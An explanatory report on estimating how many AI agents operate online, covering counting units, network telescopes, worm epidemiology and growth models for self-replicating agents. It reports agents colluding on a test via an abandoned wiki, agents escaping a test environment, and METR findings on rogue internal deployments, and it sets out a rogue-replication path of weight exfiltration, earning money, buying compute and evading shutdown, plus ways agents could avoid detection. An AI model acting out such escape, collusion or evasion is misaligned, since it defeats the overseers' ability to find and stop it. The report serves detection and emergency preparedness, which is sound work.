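# Measuring the population of autonomous software agents operating on the internet

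## What counts as an agent, and why people want a number

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as web requests or commands, towards a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do research online, and hobbyists run free ones on their own computers. No census of them exists. A company that runs an agent service can count what happens on its own machines, but everyone else has to work from traces such as a visit in a website's log, a probe that reaches an unused address or a post on a public forum. Measuring the agent population means estimating its size from these traces and having some idea of what they miss.

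Large figures for the agent population are circulating. The Axios article *The bot population bomb* quoted the investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan, who expects that meaningful use of agents would bring the world "to a trillion agents very quickly". Whether a trillion is a high or low estimate depends on what he counts as an agent.

### Agents, crawlers, scripts and worms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into real actions and feeds the results back. A system without this loop is not an agent under this definition, however good its language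 model. The loop alone is not enough either, since chess engines and self-driving cars also have one.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, applies a checkable test of whether a product can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself on a task that the user describes only in general terms. (A tool call is the model's instruction to the harness to do something, such as fetch a page or run a command.) A chatbot that can only look up one fact before it answers does not pass. The threshold of three is arbitrary, and outsiders can't see whether a program meets it, because a website operator who sees a single request cannot tell whether it was the program's only action or its fortieth.

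Most automated traffic comes from simpler programs. A crawler follows links from page to page and saves copies for a search engine or a company collecting training text. Fixed rules determine what it fetches next. A scripted bot repeats a set procedure. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) contrasts agents with scripts and macros that "execute exactly as written". If a shop redesigns its checkout page, for example, a script written for the old page fails, while an agent's model can read the new page and may find the button.

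A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it doesn't need a language model to do so. An agent that installs copies of itself on other machines is also a worm. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) produced such agents in a laboratory in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An AI company's crawler is not an agent, even if both appear under "AI" in a traffic report.

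### One request, six counts

Much of the outside evidence consists of records of web requests. A web request is a message from one computer to another requesting a page or an action, such as accepting a form. It comes from an IP address, the number the network uses to deliver the reply. Addresses don't correspond one-to-one with machines, because a whole office can share one and a program in a data centre can switch between many. The request usually also carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. The sender can write anything in that line, so an agent can present itself as an ordinary browser.

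Suppose a user asks an agent service to compare the prices of a long list of machine parts. The service starts 50 instances, or running copies of the agent, and gives each a share of the list. This design is ordinary. Reid and colleagues, who treat every running instance as a separate agent, report that commercial coding agents already hand sub-tasks to parallel workers. Each instance in our example runs for six minutes, visits eight websites and makes five requests at each. Together the instances make 2,000 requests, which the service sends from a pool of 10 addresses.

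| Unit | Total | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1 | The service, or an investigator who traces the addresses |
| Accounts | 1 | The service |
| IP addresses | 10 | The websites, if they pool their logs |
| Instances | 50 | The service |
| Sessions (one instance's visit to one site) | 400 | The websites, roughly |
| Requests | 2,000 | The websites |

The instance is closest to what most people mean by "an agent", but it is the hardest unit for outsiders to observe. If all 50 instances visited a website, its operator would see at most 10 addresses. If they all sent the same user-agent string, an ordinary log would contain little to tell them apart. Counting accounts, by contrast, overstates the population when one person opens many. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a discussion site for agents,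 to only about 17,000 people.

The count depends on the time it covers as well as the unit. The footprint, or the number of distinct instances over a period, is 50. The live population, or the number active at one moment, depends on how long the instances last. If the service starts the 50 evenly over an hour and they run for a combined 300 minutes, about five are running at any time. In general, the average live population equals the rate at which instances start multiplied by their average lifetime.

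This partly explains the trillion figure. Fifty-five million requests like this one every day, fewer than one for every hundred people on Earth, would start about a trillion instances in a year. On average, around 11 million would be running at any moment, and a single company could operate them all. A trillion is therefore not far-fetched as a count of instances started in a year, but a trillion running at once would be about 90,000 times that average.

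### Four populations

A total over all agents also mixes groups that worry different people. The groups differ in who is responsible for an agent, whether it identifies itself, and whether anyone can stop it.

Declared agents identify themselves with an honest user-agent string or through a scheme such as Web Bot Auth, which lets a site check the claim. They matter to website owners deciding which agents to admit and estimating what the extra load costs, and to anyone tracking adoption. They are the easiest agents to count, but one can learn very little about safety from counting them.

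Other agents have an operator who set them to work and can stop them, but they do not identify themselves as agents, often for innocent reasons. Someone who runs the free agent OpenClaw at home has no company issuing it an identity, and Reid and colleagues conclude that significant portions of the agent population carry no identity that anyone could verify. These agents raise concerns for reviews, forums and customer helplines, which assume that their users are human.

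Such agents can still go rogue, meaning that they act outside what their operator authorised. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents behind further incidents of this kind had permission to use the web, whereas those that breached the AI company Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test environment. The agents with web access were not authorised to collude, but they still had an operator who could presumably have switched them off.

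Criminals also run agents, which they can stop but don't want to. The concern here is that agents speed up ordinary crimes such as fraud, extortion and break-ins. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI beyond human control, excludes these cases because it treats the human as the threat actor and the AI as a tool.

That leaves agents that no operator can stop, perhaps because the operator has lost access to them or because they have copied themselves to machines the operator cannot reach. Reid and colleagues describe a "shadow population" of instances that an organisation believes it has shut down but that keep running without oversight, though they can still be traced to the organisation. Fears about loss of control concern this group. The evaluation organisation METR found in 2026 that models could start minimal rogue deployments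 inside AI companies, a result that 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses. Outside sensors would not detect a deployment that stays on a company's own computers, because it sends nothing over the open internet.

Criminal agents and agents without an operator may look identical on a network, even though they are easy to separate by definition. A criminal can release a self-copying agent and then lose the means to recall it, which moves it from the first group to the second without changing its behaviour. The difference would matter a great deal to a government under attack. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the research organisation RAND, participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

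### The safety case for counting

Most information about agents slipping out of control comes from the companies that build them. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Openly released models are even harder to monitor, since people can modify and run them unobserved. Bollinger and colleagues add that AI companies and governments may both lack good reason to watch every model and tell the right people what they find.

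Companies have also loosened the link between replication and their release decisions. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. As Air and colleagues recount, the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer blocks a release. Both companies may have had good reasons, but if a model with this ability reaches the public, people will have to rely on monitoring after release to detect replication that a release rule might once have prevented.

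A count would be most useful in an emergency. Air and colleagues point out that nobody can contain a self-spreading agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. Responders who have shut down 900 instances need to know whether there were 900 to begin with or 9,000. They would also want the number early, because the harms could be especially hard to reverse, a concern behind *RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's set of replication tests. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers a dangerous replicating system that even electromagnetic pulses or an attempt to shut down the global internet might not stop.

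According to the same paper, some replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. A count measures how widely agents have spread, but judging how dangerous they are also requires knowing what each instance can do. A hundred copies of a program that can break into hospital computer systems are more dangerous than a hundred thousand copies of a clumsy spam program.

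### Rogue replication

METR gave the fear of unstoppable agents its best-known form in 2024, under the name "rogue replication": agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, treated as a threat of their own. The idea builds on earlier work by the same group under a former name. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, had defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a cluster of abilities, and AISI later divided replication into stages that it could test separately. The path from one model to a population runs roughly like this:

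1. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, become available outside the developer's control. The agent might copy them out, a thief might steal them, or the developer might publish them. Kinniment and colleagues did not make escape part of their definition, because they wanted it to cover weights that had already leaked.
2. The agent gets money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
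3. It uses the money to obtain computing power, and installs its weights and harness there. An agent that can break into other people's machines can skip the payment.
4. The copies stay running. They keep access to their machines, avoid coming back under human control, and switch to another approach when one fails.
5. Each copy earns and installs in its turn, until the population is large. Kinniment and colleagues ask what "thousands or millions of copies" could do with years of running time: train more advanced successors, perhaps, or carry out crude crimes such as blackmail and ransomware on a huge scale.

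A population of agents that pay their own costs can grow only if they earn enough to fund new copies faster than defenders shut instances down. For example, a hypothetical instance that earns $30 a day, costs $20 a day to run, and needs $100 to set up a new copy can fund one copy every ten days. Without shutdowns, a population of such instances can grow by about 10% a day, so it grows only if defenders shut down less than about 10% of instances each day. If earnings fell to $20 a day, growth would stop even if defenders did nothing.

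Safety researchers disagree about where the real figures would lie, and so about whether rogue agents would ever reach a dangerous scale. Sceptics expect such agents to struggle at the margins of society. They argue that a population spending millions of dollars on computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation, exposed to detection in the same ways, and would become more visible the more work it did. It would also have far less computing power than the leading AI companies, so it would fall behind their models. These sceptics worry much more about AI systems that people deliberately place in sensitive jobs, and they consider replication more useful as a measure of ability than as a prediction.

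Those on the other side mostly accept that rogue agents would hold only a small share of the world's AI chips, but they doubt that anyone could get rid of the agents. Sellers around the world rent out or sell powerful chips with few identity checks, and a population split into hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, might survive the loss of many cells. Governments also might not try very hard to remove agents that caused little visible harm.

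These positions are surprisingly compatible. A small population that persists for years without growing would fit both. It would also be the hardest kind to measure, because sceptics rely on agents being visible, and a population becomes visible as it grows.

At least one forecast is specific enough to check. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, which has now passed. The swarms discovered in September numbered in the thousands and apparently had an operator, so they do not confirm the forecast, but a lack of sightings refutes it only if someone was able to detect such instances. If a network of sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of detecting any given rogue instance, a population of 100,000 should produce about ten sightings, and having none would be strong evidence against the forecast.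 If the chance is one in a million, the same sensors would detect nothing about nine times in ten even if the forecast were exactly right. Both figures assume that the sensors catch or miss each instance independently. Copies of one agent that hide in the same way would tend to escape detection together, which would make a lack of sightings even weaker evidence.

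## Listening on unused internet addresses

Outsiders can look for automated activity without anyone's cooperation by monitoring a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that no machine uses. Routers still deliver packets (the small units in which networks carry data) to the block, and a computer records them without replying. Since nobody has a reason to contact a machine that doesn't exist, the recording contains almost none of the ordinary traffic that hides intruders' probes on other networks.

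Scans are the packets that matter for counting agents. A program looking for machines to break into often doesn't know which addresses are in use, so it tries many, and some of its probes reach the telescope. Other packets are replies to forged addresses. An attacker who floods a website can put random return addresses on the packets, so some of the website's replies go to the telescope. Misconfigured machines also send packets there, such as an office printer that keeps trying to reach a server at a mistyped address. Researchers can separate most replies from scans because a packet that opens a connection carries different markers from one that answers it.

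CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego, runs the largest telescope available to researchers. According to CAIDA's *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)*, a proposal to improve the telescope, its addresses come from a block that amateur radio operators received in 1981 and left largely empty. The block held one in every 256 addresses under IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, which has about 4.3 billion addresses. In 2019 the owners sold a quarter of the block to a cloud company, and parts of the remainder now have users. *Through a Smaller Lens*, by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, puts the telescope's size in April 2025 at 10.9 million addresses, or 0.254% of IPv4. The paper compares it with two smaller telescopes, which belong to Merit, a network operator in Michigan (476,000 addresses), and SURF, the Dutch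 research network (66,300).

Even the reduced UCSD telescope receives around a million packets a second, and its equipment can't always keep up. CAIDA describes a 23-minute surge in February 2025 during which the system lost so many packets that traffic from other countries appeared to fall. CAIDA recorded 166 similar events in 2024.

### The chance of catching a scanner

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked out how likely a telescope is to record a given scanner. Suppose a program picks its targets at random from all IPv4 addresses, and the telescope covers a fraction p of them. Each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p. If the program picks each target independently, the chance that k probes all miss is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one arrives is

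P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A program that sends r probes a second for T seconds sends k = rT in total. If each probe has probability p of reaching a monitored address, the chance of detection reaches 95% when (1 − p)^k = 0.05. This gives k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

Engineers describe a block of IPv4 addresses by how many leading digits its addresses share, out of 32 binary digits in total. The addresses in a /8 ("slash eight") block share the first eight, so the block covers 1/2^8, or 1/256, of IPv4. A scanner that picks addresses at random has a 95% chance of hitting the block within about 766 probes, which takes 77 seconds at 10 probes a second. A /24 block has only 256 addresses, so the same scanner would need about 58 days to have the same chance of hitting it.

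| Telescope | Share of IPv4 | Probes for a 95% chance of detection | Time at 10 probes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| /8 block (UCSD's original block) | 0.39% | 766 | 77 seconds |
| UCSD in 2025 | 0.254% | 1,180 | 2 minutes |
| Merit | 0.011% | 27,000 | 45 minutes |
| SURF | 0.0015% | 194,000 | 5.4 hours |
| /24 block | 0.000006% | 50 million | 58 days |
| One address | 0.00000002% | 12.9 billion | 41 years |

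A small telescope is likely to detect a scanner only if the scanner keeps probing. Even a /8 telescope has less than a 4% chance of detecting a program that probes ten random addresses and stops.

Researchers can use the same fraction p to estimate how many probes were sent. If n probes reach the telescope, the best estimate is n/p, so 1,000 probes in a /8 telescope imply about 256,000 across the internet. This doesn't give the number of machines, however. Moore and colleagues show that a count of probes depends only on the number of machines multiplied by their scanning rate, so ten thousand machines sending 10 probes a second each produce the same total as a hundred sending 1,000 each. Counting distinct source addresses distinguishes these cases, but a small telescope misses many slow machines. Within an hour, a /16 telescope (65,536 addresses) would detect fewer than half of the machines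 scanning at 10 probes a second.

### Code Red and Slammer

Telescopes produced their most impressive population figures for two worms that chose their targets at random. The first, Code Red, spread on 19 July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and each infected machine sent about 11 probes a second. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, watched a /8 block and two /16 networks, and counted a source as infected if it tried at least twice to reach nonexistent web servers. They found more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, and at the peak over 2,000 new ones appeared each minute. By the formula, a /8 telescope has a 95% chance of recording such a machine within about 70 seconds, so it can have missed few machines that scanned for an hour. The researchers still call their running count a lower bound because they had only a sample of the probes.

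They could identify an earlier version of the worm even more precisely. Its author had mistakenly made every copy work through the same list of supposedly random targets, and 23 of the telescope's addresses came early on that list. A source that probed those 23 was almost certainly infected, which the researchers confirmed by reconstructing the list from the worm's code. The first three machines to probe the telescope were not on the list, so the researchers concluded that whoever released the worm had probably planted it on them directly.

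CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw a few weeks later, was much harder to measure. It sent only one probe in eight to a random address and aimed the rest at addresses near the infected machine's own, where similar machines were likely to be. As a result, the rate of probes reaching the telescope did not visibly change when CodeRedII began to spread. Moore and colleagues could not tell its victims from Code Red's without recording the contents of the packets.

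The Slammer worm of January 2003 fitted into a single packet and did not need to wait for a reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red, and that the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They calculated its total scanning rate by scaling up from networks of known size, including an unused one at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received. The rate peaked at more than 55 million scans a second. At that rate, a /16 network, which contains 1/65,536 of all IPv4 addresses, would receive about 840 scans a second.

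The number of infected machines was less certain. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, recorded 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and were sure that the true total was higher. Errors in Slammer's random number generator confined each copy to a fixed cycle of addresses. For many copies, that cycle included none of the monitored addresses, so they would have gone undetected however long the monitoring lasted. The estimate of the total scanning rate was still sound because different copies started in different cycles and together covered the internet fairly evenly.

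Dividing the scanning rate by a typical copy's speed would have given too low a count. Early in the outbreak an average copy sent about 4,000 scans a second, which would imply some 14,000 copies at the peak, less than a fifth of the number of addresses the researchers eventually recorded. Some infections came after the peak, and competition for bandwidth soon slowed each infected machine.

### Who scans the internet now

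Worms dominated early telescope recordings, but organisations that map the internet for research or business now do much of the scanning. Censys, a security company, probes every IPv4 address at least once a day, and Alpha Strike, another, does so every four hours, according to CAIDA. By 2024, as Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*, found, well-known scanning institutions were covering all of IPv4 and every port. (A port is a number in the packet that indicates which service on the machine it is for, such as web or mail.)

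Scanning was already highly concentrated in 2014, when Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman published the standard study of it. They found that 68% of scans targeted at least a tenth of the IPv4 space, according to Degen and colleagues. Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) report in *Merit Network Telescope* that 0.28% of scans produced nearly 80% of the traffic.

In two monthly snapshots from one large telescope, taken in June 2023 and February 2024, 40 to 44 known scanning organisations sent about 51% of all packets but used less than 1% of the source addresses. Knowing who these organisations are therefore helps explain where the traffic comes from, but it identifies almost none of the senders that a count would include.

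Researchers identify a source by looking up which network its address belongs to, whether the address has a registered hostname, and whether it appears on public lists of research scanners or known attackers. Small peculiarities in the packets can also reveal which scanning software produced them. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) used hostnames to identify about 5.9 million connection attempts from Censys and similar services, which was possible because these services label their own machines. For most other sources, the lookup identifies only the company that provides the connection. Almost half the scanners that reached the study's sensors in commercial clouds came from a single hosting company, Linode, and any of its customers could have been running them.

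The volume of scanning rose about 30-fold between 2015 and 2024. Most of that period came before AI agents were in common use, so a further rise would not be good evidence of agents. Long-term trends are also less reliable than they look, because the telescopes have shrunk and some recordings are missing. Ismail and colleagues found that Merit's archive of hourly recordings lacks 28,549 files between October 2005 and June 2025, or about one hour in six.

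### Scanners that miss the telescope

The formula assumes that scanners choose addresses at random, and many still behave roughly as if they did. Degen and colleagues took one /16 block from each of the UCSD, Merit and SURF telescopes and compared the sources that contacted them during the same hour. On average, 37% of the sources had contacted all three blocks. A random scanner would need to send about 74 probes a second to reliably reach all three within the hour.

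Kempen and colleagues found far less overlap. For about two and a half weeks in April 2025, they rented 336 machines from five cloud companies, set them never to reply, and compared the traffic they received with the UCSD and SURF recordings. Of 941,000 scanners, only 0.6% appeared in all three datasets. Much of the difference from the 37% probably comes from the method. They compared telescopes of very different sizes and counted a source only if it tried enough addresses or ports within 15 minutes, so many scanners that met this threshold across UCSD's millions of addresses would have missed it on the 336 machines.

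Conversely, about 6,850 scanners met the threshold on the rented cloud addresses but in neither of the much larger telescopes, which size cannot explain. These scanners looked mostly for secure web and mail services, and some of them tried more than 2,400 different ports. The scanners that appeared only in the older telescopes favoured Telnet, an outdated remote-login service common on cheap household devices. Some sources scanned addresses at certain cloud companies and skipped others.

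Richter and Berger had already warned in *Scanning the Scanners* (2019) that telescopes may severely underestimate attempts to attack particular services in particular networks. The cloud results suggest that this still happens, although they cover only one short period. Operators can also avoid well-known telescopes, which is a problem for any estimate of agents that hide.

A telescope's chance of recording such a scanner depends on its share of the addresses that the scanner might choose. If a scanner searches only one cloud company's 10 million addresses, and researchers have rented 100 of them, p is 1 in 100,000. If the scanner sends 10 probes a second, the researchers have a 95% chance of recording it within about eight hours. The UCSD telescope would never record it, even though it has more than 100,000 times as many addresses as the researchers.

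This could matter for agents that copy themselves. A copy that runs its own language model needs a machine with powerful chips, which is more common in data centres than in homes. A few hundred rented cloud addresses might therefore be better for detecting these agents than millions of old ones, at least for agents that scan. Kempen and colleagues paid about $1,400 for theirs.

### What an AI agent would leave behind

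An agent that scanned the internet at random would appear in a telescope within minutes, but it would be one source among a great many. At 10 probes a second, it would add one packet to the UCSD recording about every 40 seconds, and about 40 million other packets would arrive in that time.

A large population would be easier to notice but could still be missed. If each of the 100,000 rogue instances that the *AI 2027* variation forecast for November 2026 had its own address and scanned at random around the clock at 10 probes a second, together they would add about 2,500 packets a second to the million or so that the UCSD telescope already receives, an increase of about 0.25%. Their addresses would stand out more, because the telescope records roughly a million distinct sources an hour, and 100,000 more would be an increase of about a tenth. Someone might spot that increase if it happened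 overnight, but over several months it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. Forged source addresses further complicate the count. Degen and colleagues had to remove a burst that briefly pushed the number of apparent sources to 79 times its average.

Even a clear increase in scanning would not show that language models were behind it. An agent would most likely scan by running an ordinary scanning program through its harness, and the packets would look the same if a person had typed the command. Degen et al. and Kempen et al. sort traffic sources by network, location, port and behaviour, but neither study has a category for AI agents.

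Agents are hard to identify with a telescope because it doesn't reply to the packets it receives. A web connection normally starts with a packet that contains little besides two addresses, a port number and some technical settings. The client sends its actual request, including the user-agent string, only after the other side has replied. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguished AI web agents by how they set up encryption, how they worded their requests and how they behaved in the browser, but a telescope sees none of this because the client never gets a reply. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, describes decoys that contain planted instructions, which lead an attacking agent to reveal itself when it reads them. A telescope can't use this method because it sends the agent nothing to read.

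Most agents never scan. An agent that follows a link looks up the website's name and receives an address that a server is using, so it has practically no chance of reaching an unused block, however many requests it makes. The 2,000 requests in the earlier price-comparison example would not appear in any telescope's data. The thousands of agents that traded answers on an abandoned German wiki in September presumably didn't appear there either.

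An agent that breaks into machines can avoid scanning too. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in computer security, describes a system that takes current data on exposed machines from online search engines. Companies such as Censys have already done the scanning, so the telescope records their scans but not the agent, which connects directly to its target.

A telescope would be more useful if investigators had captured a copy of a self-spreading agent and knew what its probes looked like, as researchers did with the early version of Code Red. Those researchers could also read the worm's targeting rule in its code, but an agent may have no fixed rule. The targets its model generates may differ between copies and change after each failure, so investigators would have to run many copies in a closed network and record which addresses they probed. The resulting estimate of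 p would be rough, and dividing by it could give a population several times too large or too small.

### Shared addresses and IPv6

Telescopes count addresses, so instances that share an address look like a single source. Moore and colleagues tried to recognise shared addresses during the Code Red outbreak by their unusually high probe rates, but machines varied so much in speed that they could identify only the most obvious cases. A machine whose address changes can also be counted more than once. In August 2001 the same researchers recorded two million infected addresses over two weeks, although no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Estimating the number of machines from the number of addresses became a central problem in counting botnets.

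IPv6, the newer addressing system, has 2^128 addresses, so a program that probed them at random would almost never find a machine, and a telescope would almost never record the program. One of the telescopes in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) monitors the unassigned parts of a /32 block at an American university. The block contains 2^96 addresses, but that is the same fraction of IPv6 as a single address is of IPv4. A random scanner sending 10 probes a second would have to run for the same 41 years to have a 95% chance of hitting the block.

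Degen and colleagues note that scanners therefore use public data to pick promising IPv6 blocks, and an agent would have to do something similar. Some scanners still probe unused addresses. The three telescopes in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* received more than a billion packets from about 2,000 networks over collection periods of 7 to 16 months, while UCSD's IPv4 telescope receives over three billion packets an hour.

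## Epidemic models of self-spreading programs

Telescope counts show how far a worm has spread. Researchers fit equations from the study of infectious disease to these counts to estimate how fast the worm is spreading and how many machines it might infect. The same equations can describe AI agents that copy themselves between machines, and two laboratory experiments in 2026 provided rough values for them.

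### The simple model and Code Red

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied the simplest such model to the Code Red worm. They assumed that a fixed number of machines were vulnerable, that the worm picked its targets at random, and that an infected machine stayed infected. Their equation is

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

where a is the proportion of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected and t is the time in hours. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and compromises per hour at the start, when nearly all of them are still uninfected. The left side is the speed at which the infected proportion rises. It depends on a because every infected machine looks for new targets, and on 1 − a because some of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm. The solution is

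a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. With K = 1.8 per hour, it gives these values:

| Hours before or after T | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion infected | 0.07% | 0.45% | 2.7% | 14% | 50% | 86% | 97% | 99.6% |

These points form an S-curve on a graph, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Most of the visible outbreak happens within about four hours, although the worm has been spreading at full speed since well before that.

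Staniford and colleagues estimated K = 1.8 by fitting the curve to the hourly number of probes that reached one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, on 19 July 2001. They fitted probes rather than distinct source addresses because a count of addresses at one small site lags behind the true number of infections, while the number of probes rises in step with it.

While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and growth is exponential, so the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/K hours. For K = 1.8, that is 0.385 hours, or 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, which corresponds to a K of about 1.1. Over six hours of exponential growth, a worm that doubles every 23 minutes would infect almost 60 times as many machines as one that doubles every 37 minutes. The two estimates may differ partly because they cover different hours of the outbreak, and growth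 slows as targets run out.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. This time K was about 0.7, down from 1.8, giving a doubling time of 59 minutes. The code had not changed, so each copy was presumably scanning as fast as before but finding fewer vulnerable machines. For a worm that scans at random, K is proportional to the number of such machines, and it had fallen to 39% of its earlier value. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in the 11 days between the outbreaks.

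### Patching and congestion

Under the simple model, growth stops only when the worm runs out of targets. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added two other brakes. Owners clean, patch or disconnect their machines, which removes some that are infected and some that the worm has not reached yet. The worm's own traffic also overloads routers, so each copy scans more slowly. Their "two-factor" equation is

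dI/dt = β(t)·[N − R − I − Q]·I − dR/dt

Here I is the number of machines that are infected and still spreading the worm, and N is the total that were vulnerable at the start. R is the number that owners have removed after infection, and Q is the number they protected before infection. The bracketed term is therefore the number of machines the worm can still infect. The infection rate β(t) replaces the constant K and falls as congestion builds.

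The two models give very different estimates of the number of vulnerable machines from the same flattening curve. The simple model implies that Code Red had infected nearly all of them by about 19:00 UTC on 19 July, five hours before it stopped spreading. The two-factor model implies that it had infected about 60% by then. If 300,000 machines were infected at that point, the total number of vulnerable machines was little more than 300,000 under the simple model and about 500,000 under the two-factor model.

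The two-factor model fits the last hours better because the number of scans fell during the evening, and the simple model cannot produce a decline. The 60% comes from a model whose parameters Zou and colleagues chose to fit the data, so it is not a measurement. They also note that more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight. CAIDA, which collected the data, observed that most machines stopped scanning in the last hour, and attributed the large rise in stoppages around midnight to the worm's programmed switch from spreading to attacking. Patching may therefore explain less of the drop than the total suggests.

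### Estimating growth from noisy counts

During an outbreak, responders have only the first part of the infection curve, mixed with ordinary scanning. An alarm set to a fixed level of scanning will often go off falsely. In *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003) proposed looking for steady exponential growth instead.

The method uses a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter starts when scanning has stayed above twice its usual level for three minutes in a row. Each minute, it predicts the next count from its current estimate of the growth rate, compares the prediction with the actual count, and corrects the estimate by part of the difference. If the estimate settles around a positive constant, a worm is probably spreading. A burst of scanning from some other cause produces an estimate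 that settles around zero or doesn't settle.

The researchers tested this on simulated outbreaks among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with monitors on about a million unused addresses. The estimate had settled by the time the worm had infected 1% to 2% of the machines, a little over three hours after its release. They also derived a correction for the lag in counts of distinct addresses. The correction worked well with 131,072 monitored addresses, but the corrected figures were very noisy with 16,384.

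The internet had less unsolicited traffic then. The simulations used background noise from a network of 65,536 addresses that together received about 110 stray web probes an hour. The UCSD telescope now receives roughly 300 packets an hour for each address, although that figure covers all ports.

Zou and colleagues found a way to get from the growth rate to the number of vulnerable machines. If each infected machine sends r random probes an hour, and N of the 2^32 IPv4 addresses belong to vulnerable machines, it finds r·N/2^32 of them an hour. That is K, so

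N = 2^32·K/r

The formula needs a good value for r, which has to come from monitors close to infected machines. The published values for Code Red differ. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a slide set comparing the two worms, gives about 6 scans a second, while the telescope researchers in the previous section gave about 11. With K = 1.8, the lower rate yields 358,000 vulnerable machines, very close to the 359,000 infected addresses that the telescope recorded. The higher rate yields 195,000, or 122,000 with the slower growth implied by a 37-minute doubling time. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three could still help responders in the first hours of an outbreak if they know how rough it is.

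### Why early growth does not reveal the final size

Without knowing how a program finds its targets, one can't tell from early growth where it will stop. Suppose that two populations of self-copying agents each start with 10 instances and double once a day at first. One has 10,000 machines it could occupy and the other has a million. The simple model gives these numbers of instances:

| Day | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
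|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 158 | 160 |
| 6 | 602 | 640 |
| 8 | 2,040 | 2,553 |
| 10 | 5,062 | 10,136 |
| 12 | 8,039 | 39,349 |
| 16 | 9,850 | 395,905 |
| 20 | 9,990 | 912,937 |

On day 6 the two populations differ by only 6%, although one can grow 100 times as large as the other. Sensors that detected 1% of instances would record about six in either case. On day 8 they would record, on average, about 20 for the smaller population and 26 for the larger, and chance alone could shift either number by five. The difference becomes clear around day 10, when the smaller population has already reached half its ceiling.

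The table gives both populations the same K. Two random-scanning worms that scanned at the same speed would have different values of K, because the one with 100 times as many targets would grow 100 times as fast. This is why the formula above works for Code Red. For an agent that takes its targets from a list of exposed machines, K depends mainly on how long the agent needs to break into a machine and install a copy, and that time may be the same whether the list contains 10,000 machines or a million.

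### Births, shutdowns and a ceiling

A version of the model for AI agents has to include shutdowns, since an agent population can shrink as well as grow. One simple form is

dI/dt = b·I·(1 − I/M) − d·I

where I is the live population of instances and b is the number of working copies each one makes per day while targets are plentiful. Defenders, crashes and unpaid bills remove a fraction d of the instances each day. M is the number of machines that the agents can reach, break into (or rent) and use to run the model. If b is larger than d, the population levels off at M·(1 − d/b).

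Counting instances during early growth yields only the difference between the spread rate b and the removal rate d. A population with b = 0.25 and d = 0.05 per day grows by about 20% a day and eventually fills 80% of the available machines. With b = 1 and d = 0.8, it grows just as fast at first but levels off at 20%. Investigators would have to track how long individual instances last to tell the two cases apart.

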